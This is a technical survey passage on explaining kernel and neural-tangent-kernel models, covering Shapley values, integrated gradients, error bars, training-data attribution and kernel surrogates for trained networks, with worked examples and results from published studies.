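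Most software approximates the integral by averaging the slope over L steps. Butler and colleagues tested a rule that takes the slope at the end of each step. They compared it with the exact formula on a wine data set, where 11 chemical measurements predict a quality score and the baseline was the average of all wines of average quality. The approximation approached the exact shares as L grew. In the two-point example, the same rule gives shares that add up to 0.17 with ten steps and 0.19 with 100, when the true difference from the baseline is 0.20. The number of steps needed depends on the data and the model, and is larger for inputs far from the baseline.

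A common shortcut for large data sets replaces the kernel with a limited number of random sine and cosine waves. Individual runs of this shortcut attributed different amounts to alcohol content. Using more waves brought these attributions closer together, but a bias often remained.

### Error bars for the shares

Differentiation, integration and multiplication by a constant are linear operations, and linear operations turn Gaussian processes into Gaussian processes. Butler and colleagues use this to prove that if f is a GP, every feature's share is also a GP. Their theorem requires a kernel with continuous second derivatives. The variance of a share is

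Var(shareᵢ) = Bᵢ − Σₙₘ [(K + σ²I)⁻¹]ₙₘ AₙᵢAₘᵢ,

where Bᵢ is the variance before seeing any data, which also has a closed form for the Gaussian kernel. In the two-point example the shares are 0.44 ± 0.55 and −0.25 ± 0.42, so the data do not even settle their signs.

A feature's share has zero variance when the feature equals its baseline value, because the share is then exactly zero. The variance tends to grow as the feature moves away from that value. Butler and colleagues showed this with 500 simulated points from sin(x₁)sin(2x₂) plus noise, explaining predictions at points increasingly far from a baseline at the origin.

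The same pattern appeared in breast cancer data with 30 measurements per patient, where the model predicted how long a patient would stay free of disease. The baseline was the average patient. The method attributed the predictions to only a few measurements, and larger attributions were more uncertain. The true attributions are unknown in such data, so the experiment cannot show whether the error bars have the right width.

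A third test used house prices in New Taipei City, with six features, to check whether the units of measurement affect the shares. Integrated gradients gives the same shares if we rescale or shift the features and adjust the function to match. The shares for one house were identical with and without normalization, and an above-average distance to the subway lowered its predicted price. The shares stayed the same because the model fitted a separate length scale for each feature, and these scales can absorb a change of units. A kernel with one shared scale cannot do this, so refitting it after a change of units gives a different function and different shares.

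### Shapley values from averages over the data

Shapley values need v(S), the prediction when only the features in S are known. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, compute it without drawing random samples. They assume a product kernel, so that K(x, x′) = K_S(x, x′) · K_R(x, x′), where K_R contains the factors for the remaining features. Then

v(S) = Σₙ aₙ K_S(x, xₙ) · Σₘ wₘ K_R(xₘ, xₙ).

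The known features of x enter through K_S, and the inner sum averages the rest over the training examples.

With interventional removal, every weight wₘ is 1/n. With observational removal, the weights should favour training examples whose known features resemble those of x. Chau and colleagues obtain them from a kernel ridge regression on the known features:

w = (K_S(X, X) + nηI)⁻¹ K_S(X, x),

where η is another penalty. This avoids estimating the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which is usually the hard part.

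The last step computes Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. The weights on the subsets are chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a widely used method for arbitrary models, does the same (the "kernel" in its name is unrelated to kernel methods). The regression is exact if it includes all 2ᵈ subsets. For a breast cancer data set with 30 features, Chau and colleagues used 10,000 of the roughly one billion subsets.

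One test used 3,000 points from a curved, banana-shaped distribution, for which the true Shapley values can be derived. For interventional values, the method was exactly as accurate as KernelSHAP and much faster. For observational values, it was more accurate at every degree of curvature than a method that assumes Gaussian features.

Chau and colleagues also proved that nearby inputs get similar Shapley values. For the Gaussian kernel, the bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to the distance between the inputs. The guarantee is weaker for kernels with a kink, such as a product of Laplace kernels, where the bound shrinks only like the square root of the distance.

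The product assumption is convenient but not essential. For any other kernel, Chau and colleagues use

v(S) = Σₘ wₘ f(xₘ),

a weighted average of the model's predictions on the training examples. It requires a choice of kernel for every subset of features, to compute the weights. It is also less accurate, because the known features of xₘ only resemble those of x, whereas the product formula sets them to the right values.

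They demonstrated this version on models with a Laplace kernel. On diabetes progression data, the Laplace and Gaussian models had the same top three features. On Boston house prices, the share of land zoned for large plots was the top feature only for the Gaussian model. Since there are no true values to compare with, this could reflect a real difference between the models or the extra estimation error.

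### Shapley values with uncertainty

*Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) extends the approach to Gaussian processes with GP-SHAP. If f is a GP, each v(S) is an average of Gaussian variables and therefore Gaussian. Shapley values are weighted sums of the v(S), so they are jointly Gaussian, and their means are the ordinary Shapley values of the mean prediction.

The variance of a feature's Shapley value measures how uncertain the explanation is. It is easy to confuse with the Shapley value of the model's variance, which measures how much the feature contributes to the model's uncertainty.

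In a breast cancer model with 569 patients, two measurements had Shapley values of similar size for one patient, but one value was much less certain than the other. Taking uncertainty into account in the average importance also changed the rankings, moving "worst fractal dimension" from below "worst concave points" to above it.

If there are too many feature subsets to evaluate, sampling them adds error on top of the GP's uncertainty. A variant of GP-SHAP accounts for both. On data from 20,640 Californian housing districts, sampling error was about the same for every feature, while the GP's uncertainty varied between features. More data and more subsets reduced both, but sampling error fell faster.

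GP-SHAP requires only that functions drawn from the GP have finite averages over the data, so it does not need derivatives. All the published experiments use the Gaussian kernel.

### Exact Shapley values in quadratic time

Certain kernels make it possible to sum over all subsets without listing them. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, remove a feature from a product kernel by replacing its factor with 1. Let zₙⱼ be the factor that compares feature j of x with training example n. Then

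v(S) = Σₙ aₙ ∏ⱼ∈S zₙⱼ,

and adding feature i to S changes this by

Σₙ aₙ(zₙᵢ − 1) ∏ⱼ∈S zₙⱼ.

The Shapley weight of S depends only on its size, so for each training example we need only the sum of the products over all subsets of each size. These sums are the coefficients of the polynomial ∏ⱼ(1 + zₙⱼs) in s, and multiplying out its factors one at a time takes about d² steps. The PKeX-Shapley algorithm reuses partial products to compute the exact Shapley values for all d features in time proportional to d²n.

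They compared this with a regression on sampled subsets that used the same v(S). With 10 features, the regression's relative error fell to about 0.005 with 200 subsets. With 50 features, the error was still above 1 with 10,000 subsets and fell to about 0.05 only with 100,000. PKeX-Shapley took slightly over two seconds to explain one prediction, while sampling methods with 500 subsets took about 30 seconds.

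The speed depends on an unusual way of removing a feature, which is to set its factor to 1, as if x agreed with every training example on that feature. With all features removed, v is the sum of the coefficients, which is 0.68 in the two-point example with a penalty of 0.1. That would be the prediction for an input equal to both training points at once, which is impossible. The exact Shapley values are 0.07 and −0.14 with this baseline. They are 0.42 and −0.23 when a missing coordinate takes the value 0, which compares the prediction with one for a real input.

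The additive Gaussian processes that Mohammadi and colleagues explain avoid this problem, because they have the same zero-average parts as the model of Lu and colleagues. Adding up the parts that involve only known features is then the same as averaging the prediction over the missing ones, as long as the features are independent. The Shapley value divides each part equally among its features:

φᵢ = Σ f_T(x)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

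There are exponentially many parts, but they are built from products, so the same grouping by size works. The algorithm computes the mean and variance of every Shapley value in quadratic time. On simulated data with 22 features, it took 0.62 seconds, while listing the subsets took over 2,600 seconds to compute the means alone. Listing the subsets did not finish within five hours for 25 features, while the fast algorithm handled 100 features in a few seconds.

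The joint distribution of the Shapley values also lets us compare features. Mohammadi and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from this distribution for a model of energy use in buildings, and used them to estimate the probability that one feature matters more than another. Two features had similar average importance, but the importance of one was far more uncertain.

### Removing features from the NTK

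No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to the infinite-width NTK, so we have to use the kernel's formula to check which of them would work.

The NTK is not a product kernel, as the example with three yes-or-no inputs showed. It has no separate factor for each feature that could be replaced with 1, so neither PKeX-Shapley nor the short formula for v(S) in RKHS-SHAP applies.

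Binary features are an exception, because the quadratic-time algorithm of Mohammadi and colleagues for additive kernels applies to the NTK unchanged. When inputs are coded as ±1, the NTK's expansion into products of inputs is exactly an additive kernel built from the one-feature kernels xⱼx′ⱼ, each of which averages to zero if +1 and −1 are equally likely. With 100 such features, the expansion has about 10³⁰ products but only 101 different weights, one for each possible number of inputs in a product.

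For continuous features we have to average over data. Interventional removal needs nothing but predictions:

v(S) = (1/n) Σₘ f(x_S, xₘ,R),

where the known features come from x and the rest from training example m. With 10 features and 1,000 training examples, there are 1,024 subsets, and each requires a million kernel values, so explaining one prediction takes about a billion. Averaging over 100 examples instead of all 1,000 reduces this to 100 million. The computation is slow but feasible, since the NTK needs only lengths and inner products, which are sums over features.

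With many more features, we would have to sample subsets. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of subsets needed by fitting a Gaussian process to the values v(S). This GP is a tool for estimating the Shapley values of any model, not the model being explained.

For observational removal, the general version of RKHS-SHAP works if we supply a kernel for each subset of features, such as the NTK on only those features. The closest published evidence is the experiments with the Laplace kernel, which has the same function space as the NTK on the sphere.

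### The kink in the NTK

Derivatives are a more delicate matter. Let θ be the angle between two inputs of unit length. For small θ, the formulas for one hidden layer without biases become

NTK = 2 − θ/π − θ² + …, k₁ = 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π) − …

The angle θ between x and a training example is never negative, so it falls to zero and rises again as x passes through the example's direction. This gives the term −θ/π a sharp peak there. The NNGP kernel k₁ has no such term and has continuous second derivatives. The peak comes from the ReLU, so an NTK from a smooth activation function does not have it.

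The fitted function has a kink at each training example. At xₙ, the slope across the peak jumps by 2aₙ/π. In the two-point example without a penalty, the slope in the second coordinate at x₁ = (1, 0) is −0.24 just above the point and +0.08 just below it, so the prediction falls whichever way the coordinate moves. Since aₙ is proportional to the remaining error on example n, a noisy target that the model fits poorly produces a large kink.

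Integrated gradients can still be used here, because the slopes stay bounded and a few jumps in them do not affect an integral. But the theorem that singles out the straight line among all paths assumes continuous derivatives, so it does not apply to the ReLU NTK.

Without biases, there is even a formula simpler than the one for the Gaussian kernel. Multiplying an input by t > 0 multiplies the NTK, and hence the prediction, by t. The slopes are therefore the same all along the line from the origin to x, and the share of feature i from a zero baseline is

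xᵢ ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

This holds at any depth. If we centre the features, the zero baseline is the average example, which Butler and colleagues chose as the baseline for their patients. The model always predicts 0 at this baseline, so we should centre the targets as well.

Without biases, the kink runs along the entire line through the origin and xₙ. If a training example is explained from a zero baseline, the whole path then lies on the kink, and the shares generally have no unique value. Randomly initialized biases remove this problem by shrinking the kink to the single point xₙ, but the integral must then be computed numerically or with a longer formula.

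The next table compares the NTK with the Gaussian kernel on the two-point example, without a penalty. The baseline is (0, 0), and each pair of numbers refers to the two coordinates.

| | Gaussian, length scale 1 | NTK, one hidden layer, no biases |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (0.8, 0.6) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Prediction at the baseline | 0.44 | 0 |
| Slopes | 0.42, −0.68 | 0.97, −0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51, −0.29 | 0.77, −0.11 |
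| Shapley values | 0.49, −0.27 | 0.73, −0.07 |

The models make the same prediction and their attributions have the same signs, but the first coordinate's attribution is larger under the NTK. Much of the difference comes from the baseline, where the Gaussian model already predicts 0.44 because the origin is close to both training points. The NTK's attributions took no more work to compute than the Gaussian model's.

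### Uncertainty for the NTK

The kink causes a bigger problem for the error bars. If a GP has the NTK as its covariance, the difference between its values at two nearby inputs, divided by the angle θ between them, has a variance of about 2/(πθ) + 2. This variance is about 66 at θ = 0.01 and 639 at θ = 0.001, and it grows without limit as θ shrinks, so functions drawn from this GP have no well-defined slope. With the NNGP kernel, the variance tends to 1.

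The theorem of Butler and colleagues therefore covers the NNGP kernel but not the ReLU NTK. Integrating first does not solve the problem. For a network with random biases, the covariance between the slopes at two points on the path grows like 1/r as their distance r shrinks, except for slopes along the path, so its integral over all pairs of points is infinite. The total change in the prediction has finite variance, but the features' separate shares of it do not, unless only one feature differs from its baseline.

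GP-SHAP would still work because the functions are continuous and have finite averages. However, its error bars would describe a Gaussian process that Lee and colleagues showed does not match the variation among trained networks.

Across trained, infinitely wide networks, the shares are Gaussian with a finite variance. Each network computes the NTK regression plus a random remainder that depends linearly on the untrained network, which is a draw from the smoother NNGP. Integrated gradients is also linear, so we can apply it to each term separately, and every term has finite shares.

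In the two-point example, the shares of the first and second coordinates are 0.77 ± 0.24 and −0.11 ± 0.29 across random initializations. The second coordinate's share is negative on average, but it would be positive in about 35% of infinitely wide networks trained on these two points. An explanation of the average predictor can therefore be wrong about the sign of a feature's influence in a particular network.

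The requirements of the methods, and whether the ReLU NTK meets them, are as follows.

| Method | What it needs | Does the ReLU NTK supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of the predictor | A differentiable kernel | Yes, except at the kinks |
| Integrated gradients of the predictor | Bounded slopes along the path | Yes, unless the path runs along a kink |
| Integrated gradients with GP error bars | Continuous second derivatives of the kernel | No, but the NNGP kernel does |
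| RKHS-SHAP, short formula | A product kernel | No |
| RKHS-SHAP, general formula | A kernel for each subset of features | Yes, if we choose one |
| GP-SHAP | Finite averages and a kernel for each subset | Yes |
| PKeX-Shapley | A product kernel | No |
| Exact values for additive GPs | A sum of products of one-feature kernels | Only for inputs coded as ±1 |
| Interventional Shapley values by direct averaging | Predictions | Yes |

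### Noisy gradients

Even when slopes exist, they can be hard to interpret. In an image classifier, the slopes for all the pixels form an image, which often looks like noise for ReLU networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that this noise is a property of the function the network has learned.

They use kernel theory to argue that replacing the ReLU with a version blurred by a Gaussian leads to a smoother kernel, and so to a learned function with fewer sharp changes. They then argue that when neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in the function appear as fine grain in the image of slopes.

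To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how much they blurred the ReLU, using ten random starts on each data set. They measured the grain by the "expected frequency", which weights each spatial frequency in the slope image by its power. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency rose on average as the activation approached the true ReLU. These networks were finite, so the results support the kernel argument but don't test the infinite-width NTK itself.

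Many popular methods smooth the gradients after training. SmoothGrad, for example, averages them over noisy copies of the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that such a method explains a smoother substitute for the network, and they measure the loss of faithfulness by the difference in expected frequency between the original and the substitute. This measure can reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out, since two explanations may be equally grainy yet highlight different pixels. They instead train with a blurred ReLU, so that the unprocessed gradients are easier to read.

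For a kernel model we can write the substitute down. Averaging the slope of f over random noise ε gives the slope of

Σₙ aₙ E[K(x + ε, xₙ)],

which has the same coefficients as f but a kernel with its peak rounded off. At x₁ in the two-point example, a tiny amount of noise turns the NTK's two slopes in the second coordinate, −0.24 and +0.08, into their average, −0.08. Someone who reads this number would expect the prediction to rise when the coordinate falls slightly below zero, but the model's prediction goes down.

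## Attributing predictions to training examples, and kernels as stand-ins for real networks

The methods described so far divide a prediction among input features. Dividing it among training examples needs no special method, because every kernel model's prediction is already a sum of terms aᵢK(x, xᵢ), one for each example.

### One term for each training example

In the two-point example with a penalty of 0.1, the first training point, x₁ = (1, 0), contributes 0.84 to the Gaussian model's prediction of 0.61 at x = (0.8, 0.6). This term does not show which coordinate matters, because it depends only on the squared distance between x and x₁, which is 0.4. The term is also 0.84 at (0.37, 0) and (1, 0.63), which are the same distance from x₁, even though the first input differs from x₁ only in the first coordinate and the second only in the second coordinate.

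We can bring the features in by differentiating each term with respect to each input. Integrated gradients then splits every example's term into its value at the baseline and a share for each feature. With the baseline (0, 0), this gives:

| | Value at the baseline | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Term at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 0.62 | 0.37 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| From x₂ | −0.21 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
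| Sum | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.25 | 0.61 |

Apart from rounding, the last column is the attribution to training examples, and the bottom row is the attribution to features. Each cell in between links one feature to one training example. In a medical model, such a cell could show that a patient's blood pressure raises the predicted risk by making the patient more similar to a particular earlier patient.

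The same split works for the NTK wherever its slopes exist, but the sizes of the two terms depend on the kernel. Without a penalty, both models predict 0.66 at x, but the terms are 0.95 and −0.29 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.75 and −0.09 for the NTK.

A term is also different from the effect of removing the example. If we refit the Gaussian model with the penalty of 0.1 but without x₂, the prediction rises from 0.61 to 0.74. The second example therefore lowers the prediction by 0.14, not 0.23, because removing it changes the coefficient of x₁ too. In general, the effect of example i is

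f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)) C(x, xᵢ)/λ,

where f₋ᵢ is the model fitted without the example and C is the covariance of the Gaussian process after conditioning on all the data. This is again a weight for the training example multiplied by a kernel, but with a different weight and a different kernel.

### Axioms for attribution to examples

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, asked which attributions to training examples are reasonable, much as Shapley did for players in a game. Write φ(i → x) for the influence of example i on the prediction at x. They propose six axioms:

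- Efficiency: the influences of all the examples add up to f(x).
- Self-explanation: an example with no influence on its own prediction has no influence on any other.
- Symmetric zero: if two examples each influence themselves and the first does not influence the second, then the second does not influence the first.
- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the influences around a closed chain of examples gives the same result in both directions.
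- Continuity: the influence changes continuously with x.
- Irreducibility: the matrix of influences among any set of training examples has a determinant of at least zero.

Their theorem states that an attribution satisfies the last five axioms exactly when it has the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K is a continuous positive-definite kernel and the weight αᵢ doesn't depend on x. They call this a generalized representer. It satisfies the cycle axiom because the product around a chain contains each weight and each similarity once, and the similarities are symmetric, so the product is the same in both directions.

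The theorem needs a small correction because it allows weights of either sign, but irreducibility for a single example requires φ(i → xᵢ) ≥ 0, which rules out negative weights. Ordinary kernel regression has negative weights, such as −0.34 for x₂.

The axioms do not specify which kernel to use. The terms of a kernel model and the effects of removal both have the required form, but only the terms satisfy efficiency, since the effects of removing x₁ and x₂ add up to 0.47 instead of 0.61. Tsai and colleagues show that several popular methods for neural networks also differ mainly in their kernel. Representer points use the activations of the last hidden layer, TracIn uses empirical NTKs from several moments during training, and influence functions use gradients weighted by the inverse Hessian of the loss.

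They compared the kernels using small convolutional networks on two image and two text data sets. For each prediction, they removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those that a method ranked as lowering the prediction most, then retrained the network and measured how much the prediction rose. On CIFAR-10, the average rise was 3.26 with the empirical NTK of the trained network, 1.35 with the NTK at random initialization, and 0.14 with random deletion. The trained network's kernel also did better than the initial one on the other three data sets. This matters for the infinite-width NTK because the initial kernel approximates it in wide networks.

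The weights mattered too. Kernel ridge regression sets them from the leftover errors on the training examples, which are almost zero in a network that fits its training data. Tsai and colleagues got better results by adding up each example's errors over all of training.

### Kernel surrogates for trained networks

A trained network's output is not usually a sum over training examples, but we can imitate the network with a kernel model whose output is such a sum. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for classifiers in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They computed a kernel from the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to the similarities between each input and the training examples. The score for a class is a sum over the examples plus a constant, which they spread equally over the examples so that the attributions add up to the score.

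The full empirical NTK of a classifier has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of classes, which is too many for large problems. One approximation, the trace NTK, has a single entry for each pair of examples. It adds up the inner products of the two examples' gradients for each class and divides by the gradients' lengths, so that an input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

They measured agreement by Kendall's rank correlation τ between the probabilities that the surrogate and the network give to the correct class. If there are no ties, τ = 0.7 means that the two put 85% of all pairs of test examples in the same order. This is stricter than comparing accuracy, since two models can be right equally often on different examples. Across eight combinations of network and data set, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. For two of the networks, they also compared six kernels:

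| Kernel | What it compares | τ, ResNet-18 (images) | τ, BERT (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | Gradients for each class, normalized | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Projected trace NTK | The same gradients, randomly compressed | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Trace NTK without normalization | Gradients for each class | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | Gradient of the sum of the class scores, compressed | 0.41 | 0.72 |
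| Embedding kernel | Activations of several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Conjugate kernel | Activations of the last hidden layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The compressed version is nearly as faithful as the trace NTK and much faster to compute, taking 22 minutes instead of 1,200 hours for BERT. However, when Engel and colleagues measured how often the surrogate and the network make the same mistakes, the conjugate kernel was the best for BERT.

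For the data-attribution test, they placed a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as a single target class. A network trained on these data assigns any image with the square to that class. For each test image, they looked up the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three had been altered. With the trace NTK, this method caught every altered test image with almost no false alarms.

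The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the surrogate is faithful. The trace NTK without normalization detected 99.97% of the altered images, although its τ on those images was only 0.13. The test also doesn't identify the square in the images it finds. To find it, a person has to look at the images and notice what they have in common, or compute which pixels the similarity depends on.

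Engel and colleagues never found a prediction that a few training examples dominated. They conclude that showing only the most influential images can mislead, because the bulk of the training set drives the prediction. They think the normalization causes this spread of influence, since the attributions were less spread out without it.

The most important limitation for input features, mentioned in an appendix to the paper, is that a related type of kernel surrogate failed to reproduce the network's behaviour under gradient-based adversarial attacks. These attacks change an input slightly in the direction that affects the output most. Two models can rank test examples in nearly the same order and still respond differently to a change in one feature.

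In a ReLU network, the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weights jumps when the unit switches on, so the empirical NTK of a finite network jumps too. These jumps violate the continuity axiom. They can also make integrated gradients miss part of the change in the surrogate's prediction, because the slopes on either side of a jump don't reflect its size.

### Predicting what retraining would do

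*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linearization to predict how a network's output would change if it were trained on only part of the data. It linearizes the trained network around its final weights, compresses the gradients by random projection and applies a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression. It then averages over several networks and sets small scores to zero.

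The TRAK paper tested its scores by training networks on 100 random halves of the data. It predicted the output for each half by summing the scores of the examples in it, then correlated these predictions with the actual outputs. On an image task and a language task, TRAK was about as accurate as a method that needs thousands of retrained networks, and it used 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

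Setting small scores to zero assumes that each prediction depends on few examples. This seems to contradict Engel and colleagues only because the two groups measure different things. A large class of similar images can contribute most of a prediction in total even if removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

By 2026, this research had moved on to large language models. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library for attributing their outputs to training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Because gradient-based methods require a lot of computation, the comparison covers only models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The paper recommends how to evaluate attribution methods but does not identify a best one.

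### When the input features are words

In text classification, a kernel can give the influence of an input feature directly. Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, computed the infinite-width NTK between a single token (roughly, a word) and a whole text. Their simplest network processes each token separately and adds up the results, so a text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The kernel between a token e and a text x is

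K(e, x) = ρ · (number of times e occurs in x) + μ · (length of x),

where ρ and μ depend on the variances of the initial weights. During training, the score of e changes at the rate

(1/m) Σ g(−y s(x)) y K(e, x),

summed over the m training texts. Here y is the label, +1 or −1, s(x) is the text's current score, and g is the logistic function, which gives more weight to texts that the network still gets wrong.

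In an example with ρ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the two training texts are "good film", labelled +1, and "a very bad film", labelled −1. If all scores start at zero, g is ½, and the initial rates are +0.20 for "good", −0.30 for "bad" and −0.05 for "film". A word that appears in neither text also gets −0.05, because the negative text is longer. Every word's rate includes this −0.05, which Sun and colleagues call a feature bias.

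The formula predicts that the network learns which tokens occur with which label. They checked this on film reviews with networks only 64 units wide. Tokens at least three times as frequent in one class as in the other received scores in the expected direction. The bias also appeared. When they made the initial output weights much smaller, the ReLU network's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 67.3%, while networks with smoother activations hardly changed.

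They also analysed a simple self-attention model and a convolutional model, and found that these too mostly add up the scores of individual tokens. They therefore predicted that putting "not" before a negative adjective would make the phrase more negative, since "not" occurs more often in negative reviews. This happened in the trained self-attention model. A model that multiplies the representations of neighbouring words handled such phrases better.

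This is the most direct explanation of feature influence derived from an infinite-width NTK, but the evidence for it is limited. Counting how often words occur with each label would predict the same directions, so the experiments hardly test the kernel's more specific predictions. The method also relies on the network adding up contributions from tokens or short phrases. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the many layers, nonlinear activations and normalizations of a full transformer make the analysis much harder.

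### Kernels before and after training

A kernel from a trained network can predict far more accurately than one from an untrained network. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, studied a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from the proportions of its chemical elements. The network's mean error was 2.11 K. Kernel ridge regression had a mean error of 2.24 K with the trained network's NTK and 21.7 K with the NTK at random initialization.

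Poor tuning probably explains part of this gap. The average transition temperature was 17.5 K, so predicting 0 K for every material would have given an error of about 17.5 K. A large enough penalty pushes any kernel model's predictions towards zero, so a better choice of penalty should have reduced the initial kernel's error. But an error of 17.5 K would still be about eight times the trained kernel's.

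Kaplan and colleagues used the trained kernel to find related materials. YbRh₂Si₂ was among the neighbours of CeCoIn₅, although the two share no elements. Physicists study both for their unusually heavy electrons, but the network was not given this information. The similarity is informative, but it does not show which elements matter. It cannot come from shared inputs here, so finding out how each element contributes would require differentiating the kernel or the network.

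When a kernel comes from a trained network, the training examples also shape the kernel itself, so the sum over examples does not fully separate their contributions. If we removed one example and retrained, its term would disappear and all the other similarities would change too. The terms therefore explain the prediction given the kernel, but not how the examples shaped the kernel.

### Does the infinite-width kernel describe a real network?

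In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the infinite-width kernel against networks with 10,000 units per layer. They simulated 50 data sets, each with 1,000 inputs of 15 features, and drew the targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer and biases. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data.

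| Model | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 | −7.4% |
| NTK used to simulate the data, and its two-layer version | 0.063 | 0.063 | +0.01% |
| NTK with the original scaling of Jacot and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 | −0.1% |
| NTK without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 | +3.4% |
| NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 | +0.2% |

Adding a layer reduced the network's error but left the NTK's error unchanged or increased it. If wide networks were equivalent to NTK regression, both errors should have changed in the same way. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

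The comparison between one and two layers is weak evidence for this. The data came from the one-layer kernel, so no other kernel could do better on average. The two-layer networks had lower error than the one-layer networks, but they also trained for 6,000 passes through the data instead of 3,000, which could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues find it suspicious that the NNGP kernel does as well as the NTK, because the NNGP kernel describes untrained networks. But regression with the NNGP kernel does learn from the data, like a wide network that trains only its output weights.

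The networks' errors were about three times those of the matching kernels, and this gap is harder to dismiss. In theory, the only difference at infinite width is a random remainder from the starting weights, equal to the error the regression would make if it had to predict an untrained network's output. Such outputs are smoother than the simulated targets and vary less, so the remainder probably explains only a small part of the gap. Unfinished training seems a more likely cause, since kernel regression solves for its coefficients exactly while the networks took a limited number of small steps. If so, the theorem still holds, but an explanation of the fully trained kernel model would be wrong about these networks.

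How well a kernel can stand in for a language model may depend on the stage of training. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) argues that a simplified version of the attention mechanism stays outside the lazy regime at realistic sizes, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear in the weights. This linearization is around the pretrained weights, so the relevant kernel is the pretrained model's empirical NTK, which reflects its earlier training, and the formula for random weights at infinite width does not apply.

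### An exact kernel that depends on the training path

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, avoid the assumptions of infinite width and tiny steps by letting the kernel follow the network through training. In each step of gradient descent, the weights move along a straight line. The change in the output at x is the average gradient at x along that line, multiplied by the movement of the weights. The movement is itself a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples. Adding up all the steps gives

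f(x) = b + Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢₛ Kₛ(x, xᵢ),

where b is the starting output, aᵢₛ is the learning rate times the negative derivative of the loss for example i, and Kₛ compares the average gradient at x during step s with the gradient at xᵢ at the start of the step.

A network with two weights can show the difference from a fixed kernel. Let f(x) = uvx, starting at u = 1 and v = 0, with one training example at x = 1 whose target is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. After two steps, the network predicts 0.84 at x = 1, whereas the kernel from the starting weights gives 0.75. Recomputing the kernel at the beginning of each step, as earlier path kernels did, gives 0.81, and averaging it along each step gives the network's prediction exactly.

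The formula is exact with a constant b only if the untrained network gives the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. In general, the result is a sum of many kernel models, one per training step, but it reduces to a single kernel model if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training. They achieve this for classifiers by treating the log-probabilities as the output, because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's log-probability is always −1. The network's changing errors are then included in the kernel instead of in the kernel model's weights on the training examples.

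They reproduced the outputs of a small network to machine precision on artificial data with three classes. For a convolutional network on MNIST, they used 200 gradients per step because one was not enough to match the predictions. The method must store the weights and compute a gradient for every training example at every step, which is impractical for large networks.

Unlike the infinite-width theorem, this equivalence holds whether or not the network is lazy. But we have to train the network to find out what the kernel is, so we have no formula to inspect in advance. The kernel also doesn't predict the effect of removing an example, because the weights would have taken a different path during training.

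The path kernel gives an exact account of how much each example changed the prediction during training. But it adds no information about the total influence of each input feature, because the kernel sum equals the network's output at every x and so has the same slopes, Shapley values and integrated gradients. Getting these from the network directly takes much less computation.

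## Whether infinitely wide networks have internal features to interpret

Finite networks may have an advantage on the last of the five questions, which is what a model computes internally. Researchers sometimes find a hidden unit in a trained network that responds to curves in an image, or a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of units) that tracks a grammatical property. They can then change its value and see how the output changes.

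The advantage has limits. The sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool, approximates a layer's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a long learned list. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that different runs of the tool can produce different lists, that a list may omit important features, and that the network is not guaranteed to use the directions on it. Even so, there is something to inspect, whereas a common argument holds that the NTK limit leaves nothing to inspect.

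### The argument that hidden units stay random

The Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* gives a simple version of the argument. In the lazy regime, each hidden unit's movement shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows, so training changes the network's output while each unit keeps the function it had at random initialization. A unit that detects cars would have to exist by chance before training.

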